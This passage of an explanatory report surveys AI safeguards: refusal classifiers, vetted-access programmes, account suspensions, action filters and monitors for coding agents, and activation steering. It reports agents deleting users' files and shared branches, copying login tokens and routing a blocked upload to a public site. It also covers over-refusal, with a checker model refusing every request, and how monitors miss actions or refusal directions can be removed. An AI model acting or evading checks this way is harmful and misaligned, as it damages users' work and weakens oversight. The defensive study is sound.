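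*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defended its original choice of a hidden safeguard. The company said the hidden safeguard was narrower, with very few false positives, and quicker to ship because making a visible one robust takes time. The forum user frb reposted the rest of the statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. There, Anthropic said the visible safeguard's extra false positives would last until it improved the classifiers, and told users how to report a mistaken flag.

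A hidden mistake probably does more harm than a visible one. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question, try another model or complain, but without one may spend days on bad code. Anthropic's argument is reasonable if only the number of mistakes matters. But if a visible fallback does 0.2 units of harm to a wrongly flagged user and a hidden limit does 1, the visible safeguard could make up to five times as many mistakes before it did more harm overall.

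Hidden limits also affect people whom the classifier never flags, because they can't tell whether a bad answer is an ordinary mistake or the result of a limit. How much this should worry them depends on their work. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are bad anyway, and every limited answer is bad too. If the limit affects 0.03% of a customer's requests, which is the average, it would explain fewer than 1 in 100 of their bad answers. If a developer trains models all day and the limit affects 5% of their requests, it would explain about half. Anthropic's traffic figure was therefore reassuring to most customers but of little use to those who were angry.

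Another drawback of a hidden classifier is that users can't report its errors. Anthropic says such reports help it tune its classifiers. Outsiders also had no way to check the claim that there were very few false positives.

The best defence of hiding the limits is that attackers learn from feedback, and with a notice they would know at once whether an attempt had failed. This is true, but Anthropic had published the policy's existence. A well-funded rival would have been watching for weak answers, while a small company like Ready's probably wouldn't have read page 13 of a 319-page document. In this case, secrecy may have mostly burdened the people Anthropic was least worried about.

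Making the limits visible settled only the complaint about secrecy. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued that a lab worried about the pace of AI should stop using its own best model for frontier work and let everyone else use it. Both objected to the aim of the restriction, which no change to how it works can address.

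### Access for vetted users

When a criminal and a hired security tester send identical requests, the operator must find out who is asking to avoid flagging the tester by mistake. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a programme that gives security professionals more freedom once the company has checked their identity, and an invitation-only route to even more permissive models. The company still forbade stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission.

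The programme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for Blue covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product. Red, which gives access to the specialist cybersecurity models, requires separate approval.

Anthropic's version has three tiers. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

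| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work it allows | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
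| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices. Approved users may still have some requests blocked by mistake.

People on the free plan can't apply for approval. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier, so someone who writes exploits alone to demonstrate flaws needs an organisation's backing. A small testing company without recognised credentials has to be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show recent work for a client. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs further permission to work for clients. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

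Some exclusions depend on the applicant's customers or where it operates. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and promises more caution with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions may be sensible, but for a legitimate defender in an excluded country, the result is the same as a false positive that no evidence can correct.

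Biologists had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in what became its Life Sciences Verification Program. The program gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards suited to research and keeps the other safeguards in place. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations. By November, about five months after Fable 5's launch, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's similar programme for biology asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. An amateur or a scientist between jobs would struggle to meet that last condition.

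Applying for verification takes a user a long time once but avoids many short delays from wrong flags. If applying takes five hours and each wrong flag wastes five minutes, verification saves time only for someone who expects more than 60 wrong flags. A professional tester might reach that number in a month, but a student or a programmer with an occasional security question never will. The operator therefore still has a reason to make the ordinary classifier more precise.

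Trusted accounts are also attractive to thieves, a danger O'Brien and colleagues raised in their hypothetical case. Anthropic tries to limit this risk with security requirements. Even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins from 15 December 2026, and will no longer accept long-lived access keys. Each requirement makes theft less likely but also excludes a few more small organisations.

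An operator can avoid much of this vetting by restricting the model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user direct the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product has Mythos scan a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask Mythos to exploit them. This suits a company that wants its software fixed but is no use to a tester whose job is to prove that an attack would work.

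### Suspending accounts

A mistaken flag does the most harm when it leads to action against an account, because the user loses their future harmless requests as well as the one that looked suspicious. OpenAI may cut off access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and it acknowledges that this will sometimes affect legitimate security work. The cutoff lasts seven days, but a customer can ask support to restore access sooner.

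Waiting for several flags before acting protects most users but not specialists. Suppose an operator suspends anyone with five flags in 1,000 requests. If the false-positive rate for ordinary users is 0.05% and the errors are independent, about 1 in 6,000 of them will reach five by accident. A security tester whose legitimate requests trigger the classifier 2% of the time can expect about 20 flags and will almost certainly be suspended. Repeated flags are good evidence of misuse only when the classifier doesn't systematically flag legitimate work in the user's profession.

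The scope of a suspension matters even more, because many businesses build products on OpenAI's models and a single business may serve thousands of people. If the business attaches a separate identifier to each person, which takes little engineering, OpenAI can suspend only the suspicious user, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. For a product with 10,000 daily users, suspending the organisation for a week would remove 70,000 user-days of access, compared with seven for suspending one user.

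Under Anthropic's verification programme, a clerical mistake can interrupt work across an organisation. If an organisation with Red Team Access on the developer console exceeds its 75 seats, even because an administrator added one person too many, every workspace loses the extra access until the organisation is back within the limit.

Appeals correct some wrongful suspensions, but the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many there were. Suppose an operator suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 of the owners appeal, and 20 win. At least 2% of the suspensions were wrong, assuming the reviewers got those 20 right. If the owners who never appealed were wrongly suspended as often as those who did, the figure would be 20%. The true rate could be even higher if a seven-day suspension usually ends before an appeal seems worth the trouble. To estimate it, the operator would have to review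 a random sample of all suspensions, including those nobody contested.

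## Filters and monitors on the actions of agents

Blocking requests, weakening answers and suspending accounts guard against users who want something harmful, but an AI agent can also do damage while carrying out an ordinary request. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files while working as a programming agent. In the most common case, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, the model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). A classifier reading the requests would not have flagged them, because only the command was dangerous.

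*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from Anthropic's log in which agents deleted shared branches (parallel versions of a codebase) after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to an internal cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user would have approved. Agents also misjudge what an action will affect, and hostile text in a web page or file can redirect them. An action filter can stop the damage in all these cases because it checks the proposed action, whatever the cause.

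### How auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had turned these prompts off. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these approval decisions.

Fixed rules cover the simplest cases. The agent may read and search files without a check, since that changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo a bad edit. Most other actions go to the classifier, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

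The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the proposed one. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for approval, and it removes the results of earlier actions because they may contain hostile text. As a result, if an agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

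The classifier then applies more than twenty rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside the organisation and interfering with other people's work, and a short list of exceptions. It must also judge whether the user authorised the action itself, not just the goal behind it. Under Anthropic's instructions, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

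As in two-stage screening of chat, a fast check first gives only a yes or no, and Anthropic instructs it to err towards blocking. If it would block an action, the classifier examines the same input again, reasoning step by step, and this slower check determines whether the action is blocked.

When Claude Code's auto mode denies an action, it gives the agent a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. In one case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the user takes over, or the program stops if it is running unattended.

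### Fewer interruptions, more misses

Anthropic measured the fast check alone and then the two together.

| | False blocks on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overstepping actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the ordinary calls, the slow check cut false blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also let through more of the actions that users would not have wanted. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how common such actions are. If they make up 1 in 1,000, then in every 10,000 actions the slow check makes about 810 fewer false blocks and misses one more unwanted action. The slow check is worth having if that missed action does less harm than roughly 800 needless retries. If 1 action in 100 is unwanted, the break-even point falls to about 80 retries for each additional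 missed action. Most programmers would probably accept either trade, but someone working on a hospital's live records might not.

The 17% is uncertain because, with only 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee denied or that a later review flagged.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without meaning to let the agent overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

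### False blocks over a long task

Small error rates add up when an agent takes many steps. If each check has an independent probability *f* of a false block, the chance of at least one in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked, a task of 100 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false block. With the fast check alone, a false block would be almost certain, and the average task would have eight or nine. The chance of missing at least one harmful action grows in the same way.

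A false block doesn't usually end the task, because the agent is told why the action was blocked and tries another way. This makes auto mode much less disruptive than a filter that has the same error rate but halts the agent at every block.

The 33% figure assumes that errors are independent, but errors within a task often aren't. An agent that restarts live services will propose many similar commands, and a classifier that wrongly blocks one is likely to block the next. Suppose, in an extreme case, that the classifier wrongly blocks 10% of actions in 4% of tasks and none in the rest. The average rate is still 0.4%, but only about 4% of tasks have any false blocks, and those have about ten each. If one of those tasks runs unattended, it could easily reach three denials in a row and stop.

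Counting affected tasks directly avoids this problem. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the payroll software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Some of those denials were presumably correct, so fewer than 10% of sessions had a false block, though many sessions may have had far fewer than 100 checks.

### Why independent tests find more errors

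*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 scenarios and got far worse results. The agent had to cancel jobs, delete old files, delete code branches or restart services, often on vague instructions. It attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (19.8%) and let through 115 of the 142 forbidden ones (81%).

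Ji and colleagues note that these rates are not estimates of what an ordinary user would see. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as a user's old jobs next to a colleague's similarly named jobs. More than half the attempted actions were forbidden, which would be very unusual in normal work.

Auto mode's exemption for edits inside the project folder explains less than half of the misses. The test environment kept its records of jobs and files in that folder, so 93 of the 253 actions were edits that the classifier never checked, and 51 of those were forbidden. Of the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

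Some of the false positives are debatable. The answer key treats "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" as permission to cancel the job, whereas Anthropic instructs its classifier to be conservative about such hints. *SteerBench-Work* makes a similar criticism, that holding back may be defensible when authorisation is ambiguous. Retries also inflated the count, since 13 of the 22 false blocks came from attempts to restart services, where the agent retried blocked commands one by one and each attempt counted separately.

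Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for the misses in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose filters missed 54% to 93% of forbidden actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files but did not say that colleagues' files were off limits.

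Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits and had the filters judge the same actions again. The baseline differs a little from the original run because the filters don't always make the same decision about the same action.

| Filter | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
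| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell. The agents also improved, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated. Clearer instructions may therefore be the least disruptive safeguard, since they block nothing the user wanted. However, the sentences stating the limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, and Yang and colleagues didn't test partial instructions.

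Replacing Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reduced misses from 10 to 1 out of 24. This happened only because Opus refused to answer every time it reached the slow check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Over-refusal can evidently affect the safeguard as well as the model it protects.

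A filter may also need information about a command's effects. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that runs each command in an isolated environment, records what changes, and undoes the changes if it blocks the command. The filter was tested on 102 pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where a tool did hidden damage in one version and none in the other. With the record of effects, the filter wrongly blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 61.8% for the same model without the record. It also blocked the damaging command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

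Asking the model to predict the effects instead reduced the damage about as well, but left the false blocks at 61.8%. The isolated run added only about half a second to each command that the filter allowed. The isolated run works only for effects that the filter can undo. A sent email can't be taken back, for example, so Wu and colleagues turned off network access.

### Compared with human approval

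A filter that misses about one overstepping action in six still compares well with the people it replaces. For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt.

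The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have brought back all the prompts.

Fatigue seems to be a large part of the problem. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably for safe commands, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People apparently pay attention to approval requests when the requests are rare and the decisions are important.

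The study's testers had no project of their own to lose, and a programmer responsible for a company's database might be more careful. A more serious limit is that the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not publish a new false-positive rate with these results.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each, so the filter may not account for the whole gap.

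In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each action himself when he works on the company's production systems. Reserving human approval for such work also keeps the number of prompts low enough for people to read them.

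### Sandboxes and permission lists

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Codex*, the agent has no network access by default and can typically edit files only in the current workspace. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if the agent is persuasive or the request is vague. An agent confined to its workspace can't delete the user's home folder by mistake.

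The same limits stop harmless work, such as downloading a software library or running a test that needs a remote database. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Codex even mundane network calls and simple scripts could require approval, which made long unattended sessions nearly impossible.

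Users respond by loosening the limits. A sizeable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let shell commands through. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Most of the GPT-5.6 deletions also happened with full access and no sandbox. A strict limit can therefore protect people less than a looser one they would have kept.

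Permission lists, which name commands that the agent may always or never run, can be much narrower than a sandbox. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. The ban reliably prevents some terrible mistakes, but it also stops the agent from clearing out a folder of temporary files.

Lists also can't express most of the rules people care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared plain-language security rules that programmers had written for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and human checks suggested the true share was much lower. For example, no list of commands can enforce "never commit secrets", because the command is the same whether or not the file contains a secret.

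OpenAI combines a sandbox with a classifier. Codex works freely inside the sandbox, and when it wants to do something outside, a separate agent called Auto-review approves or denies the action. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720.
- It denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of these and stopped to ask the user after three.

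Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. Because so few actions reach the reviewer, about seven in a task of 100, the risk of a false block also grows more slowly as a task gets longer. Auto-review denied 0.9% of a sample of actions that users had approved. At that rate, seven independent reviews would have about a 6% chance of at least one false block. Some of the denials in the sample may have been right, since people approve actions so readily.

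Auto-review, the Codex filter, caught 90.3% of synthetic overstepping actions in OpenAI's test but missed 93% in Yang and colleagues' tasks. Unstated rules explain most of that difference. The filter also weighs how much damage an action could do. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always citing their small scale or reversibility. Yang and colleagues count these approvals as misses, but some users might consider them proportionate.

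### Monitoring after the fact

A monitor that alerts people afterwards doesn't interrupt the agent. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company handles alerts from security software on its employees' computers. An AI system reads the Codex logs to find out what the user asked for, what the agent did and who approved it. It passes its analysis to the security team, who separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real incidents.

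False alarms take up reviewers' time, and users lose some privacy because the logs can include their prompts. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, with 50 checked actions in each. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.4% of actions would produce 2,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 21 full-time reviewers. A monitor that judged whole sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 100 a day, enough for one reviewer. Anthropic tested its misuse monitor for Fable 5 at that 1% rate.

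Published figures on real alert volumes are scarce, but Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions gives a hint. More than 93% of the sessions contained no serious unrequested harm, so a team looking only for serious accidents would have found few. The other flags weren't all false alarms, because a session could contain milder harm or harm that the user had asked for.

Late detection is a bigger drawback when the damage is permanent. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. With YoloFS, 35.3% of their dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% under their own filter. Of the 36 runs in which the agent undid nothing, 33 ended badly. On another benchmark, which included leaked credentials, YoloFS did no better than having no approval system, partly because nobody can take back a password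 that the agent has already sent.

When people can still correct an agent's work, reviewing it afterwards is often enough. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) recommends automated review of AI-written code as one such check. A reviewer who finds a bug before the code goes into use can have it fixed, and the agent doesn't have to wait for permission to write the code.

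## Steering a model's internal activity

Activation steering changes a model's internal computation, whereas classifiers and action filters check what goes into the model or comes out of it. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next, and an operator can alter these numbers to make a refusal more likely, for example. Most published tests use small models with public weights.

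### Finding and applying a direction

To find a steering direction, researchers run a model on two sets of prompts, such as prompts it refuses and prompts it answers. They record the activations at a chosen layer, average them over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction *v* of length 1. To push the model towards refusal, they add some of *v* to the activations *h*:

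*h′* = *h* + *a*·*v*

The number *a* sets the strength of the push. To remove the direction instead, they use

*h′* = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*

Here *v*·*h*, the reading along *v*, is a number that measures how far the activations point in that direction. The formula subtracts that much of *v*, so the new reading is zero.

Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the internal activity of each model they studied largely controlled refusal. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), removing this direction suppressed refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Other researchers argue that refusal involves several directions.

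A toy example with two activations shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first activation rises when a text concerns poison and the second when it concerns doses of medicine. Harmful prompts average (4, 3) and harmless ones (0, 0). Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). This vector points partly towards doses because people who ask about poisoning someone also ask about doses.

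A nurse's question about a safe dose has activations (0, 5). Its reading along *v* is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so removing the direction gives (0, 5) − 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−2.4, 3.2). This removes more than a third of the information about doses. A pharmacist's question about treating an overdose, at (4, 8), has a reading of 8 and also becomes (−2.4, 3.2). The two questions differed only along *v*, so the next layer now processes them identically.

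Adding the direction moves both questions by the same amount, so the difference between them is preserved. Adding it at strength 5 moves the nurse's question to (4, 8), where the pharmacist's question started. If the model refuses any question with a reading above 6, it now refuses the nurse's question.

### Why steering every request is blunt

Steering can change just one direction among thousands, but the operator applies the same push to every request, harmful or not. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with seven kinds of jailbreak. The share of attacks that failed rose from 48% to 100%. However, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 4%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 81% to 65%. Gemma 2 9B, steered the same way, solved none of the maths problems.

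Weaker steering does less damage but also protects less. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together as steering gets stronger, so changing the strength is much like changing a classifier's threshold.

*OPIUM* (2026) shows the same trade-off. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with a standard refusal direction cut its compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut its full answers to harmless prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. An optimised version raised full answers to 61.3%, higher than with no steering, but harmful compliance rose to 27.5%, which reversed nearly three quarters of the reduction.

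Researchers had hoped to get cleaner directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, each ideally representing one concept. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified the features linked to refusal. The model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on several general tests, even on safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal, so the features probably affect more than refusal.

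### Steering only when a condition is met

One improvement is to steer only requests that look harmful. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a method called CAST, which uses a second direction to detect them. CAST compares the prompt's activations with that direction once, before the model answers, and steers the model toward refusal only if the match is close enough. It then applies the steering at every token of the answer. CAST therefore contains a simple classifier, and a harmless request that it flags by mistake is steered at full strength.

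In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) compared CAST with three other methods on four models of three to eight billion weights. They started with 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless lookalikes. Five of the lookalikes copied the prompt's structure, and the other five copied its alarming words. The table averages the results over the four models. MMLU measures general knowledge.

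| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless lookalikes not refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | 63.8% |
| Same push for every request | 90.2% | 51.5% | 47.3% |
| Push only if a condition is met (CAST) | 72.5% | 80.3% | 62.5% |
| Strength adjusted to each prompt (AdaSteer) | 85.3% | 83.1% | 57.8% |
| Harmless activity left unchanged (AlphaSteer) | 79.8% | 89.7% | 56.8% |

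CAST barely affected general knowledge, but the models still refused about a fifth of the lookalikes. On Llama 3.1 8B, the MMLU score fell by 0.07 percentage points, while the share of lookalikes refused rose by 26.3 points. An operator who tested only general knowledge would have missed almost all of the disruption.

Sheng and colleagues found nearly the reverse. With their version of CAST, the same model still answered 90% of XSTest's safe prompts but scored zero on two sets of maths problems, apparently because the condition classified maths as malicious requests. The original CAST paper warns that the method is highly sensitive to its settings, which may explain the difference. Operators can't infer much from either result about how CAST would perform on their own traffic.

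Later methods apply the condition for intervening more finely. *GAPS* (2026) tests it at each step of the answer, separately for each number in the list of activations.

### Leaving harmless activity unchanged

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed push with one that depends on the request:

*h′* = *h* + *a*·Δ*h*

The matrix Δ is a table of numbers that turns the activations, *h*, into a push, Δ*h*. To build it, researchers collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the directions those activations hardly use, called the null space. They restrict Δ to respond only to these directions and fit it so that Δ*h* is close to the refusal direction for known harmful prompts. For harmless prompts like those in the collection, Δ*h* is nearly zero.

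In the toy example, suppose the first number was zero for every harmless prompt in the collection. Δ would then not depend on the second number, and the nurse's question at (0, 5) would get no push. The pharmacist's question at (4, 8) would still get one, because nothing like it was in the collection. The method protects only the kinds of harmless request that the operator included.

In Sheng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer stopped 91.9% of attacks, and the model still answered 91.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Its GSM8K score was 84%, slightly higher than without AlphaSteer. Canesse and colleagues found more disruption with the same method and model. The share of harmless lookalike prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 97.1% to 73.8%, mostly because it refused those with the same structure as harmful prompts. Its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points, and the scores of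 Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B each fell by about ten. The lookalikes resembled each model's own failures much more closely than XSTest's prompts do, so they were probably a harder test. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that also read images.

The ranking changed on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion weights. With AlphaSteer, the model refused 79.7% of harmful prompts but let through only 74.8% of the lookalikes. With the same push applied to every request, it refused 62.5% and let through 94.5%. If an adequate method had to refuse at least 75% of harmful prompts, only AlphaSteer would qualify. If the threshold were 60%, three methods would qualify, and the uniform push would be the least disruptive of them. However, Canesse and colleagues tested each method at only one tuned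 strength, so a stronger uniform push might have looked as bad on Scout as it did on the small models.

### Limiting activity to a normal range

Activation capping does nothing until a reading leaves its usual range. For a floor τ, the formula is

*h′* = *h* − min(*v*·*h* − τ, 0)·*v*

If the reading *v*·*h* is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activations stay the same. If the reading is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. For example, if τ is 2, a reading of 3 stays at 3 and a reading of −1 becomes 2.

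In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used capping to keep models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They subtracted a model's average activations when playing characters, such as a ghost or a bard, from its average when answering normally. Models with low readings along the resulting "assistant axis" were more likely to give harmful answers. Some jailbreaks work by giving the model a character to play, but readings can also fall when a distressed user confides in the model or presses it about its consciousness.

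They capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that combined such a jailbreak with a harmful question. Capping didn't reduce performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. In one replayed conversation, the original Llama had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version treated them as signs of serious distress.

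This is the most encouraging result for steering so far, but none of the four general tests measures over-refusal or creative writing. Requests for a particular authorial voice also lowered the readings, so a novelist might notice the floor more than a programmer. The floor was close to the average reading for normal answers, so it probably changes many of them slightly.

A floor that suits one setting may not suit another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated in English did not transfer to other languages. A normal reading also doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. In *ContextEcho* (2026), steering Qwen 3 32B during long coding sessions restored its reading on the assistant axis but not the behaviour the test measured.

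### Steering against over-refusal

An operator can also steer a model's internal activity away from refusal so that it turns down fewer harmless requests. *EmoRSS* (2026), which studies refusals triggered by emotional wording, found that this worked, but that stronger steering also made the model comply with harmful requests more often. This would be expected if the same directions control both kinds of refusal.

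The choice of layer may help a method treat harmful prompts differently from wrongly refused ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues saw a difference between the activations for the two groups at layer 13, but the groups overlapped more in deeper layers. Such a method should therefore probably read the activations before the overlap increases. SCANS steers only selected layers for this purpose.

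Reverse steering weakens a safeguard that the model already had, so it is riskier than it may appear from a falling over-refusal rate. An operator who uses it should retest the model on harmful requests. The result may still be acceptable if a separate classifier catches most of the additional harmful answers.

### Side effects that are hard to predict

According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a steering direction can work on some prompts but fail, weaken or reverse on others. An average result can therefore hide users for whom steering does the opposite of what the operator wanted.

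In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested whether operators could avoid side effects by setting a limit on them in advance. Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in four models, for 56 cases in total, and allowed accuracy on three general tests to fall by at most one percentage point. In 32 cases, no useful amount of steering met the limit. The other 24 cases each had a setting that did, but only nine of those settings still met the limit on new questions and changed the behaviour as intended. The test was deliberately strict, so some of the failures may reflect small samples rather than real damage. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings passed.

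Even those limits covered only the abilities that Raj had chosen to protect. Under the three-point limit, scores on GSM8K, a maths test that the limit did not cover, fell by about ten points on average. The study used only 64 GSM8K problems, and 14 of the 56 individual falls were clearly more than chance. Results on multiple-choice questions also carried over poorly to written answers, where steering towards refusal slightly lowered the average refusal score, from 2.62 without steering to 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4.

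*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models. Steering one behaviour changed another in 33–50% of the pairs tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but some exceeded one point.

These effects can also be lopsided. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be more thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. A common safety check measures how similar two directions are, on the assumption that similar directions have similar effects. That similarity is the same whichever direction is used for steering, so it can't predict opposite effects like these. It explained at most 23% of the variation. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on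 refusal either.

Proponents can reply that side effects follow patterns, even if this check misses them. Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that uses only the unsteered model. Among the effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) also identified some sparse autoencoder features that would steer more cleanly, but the best predictors differed between models.

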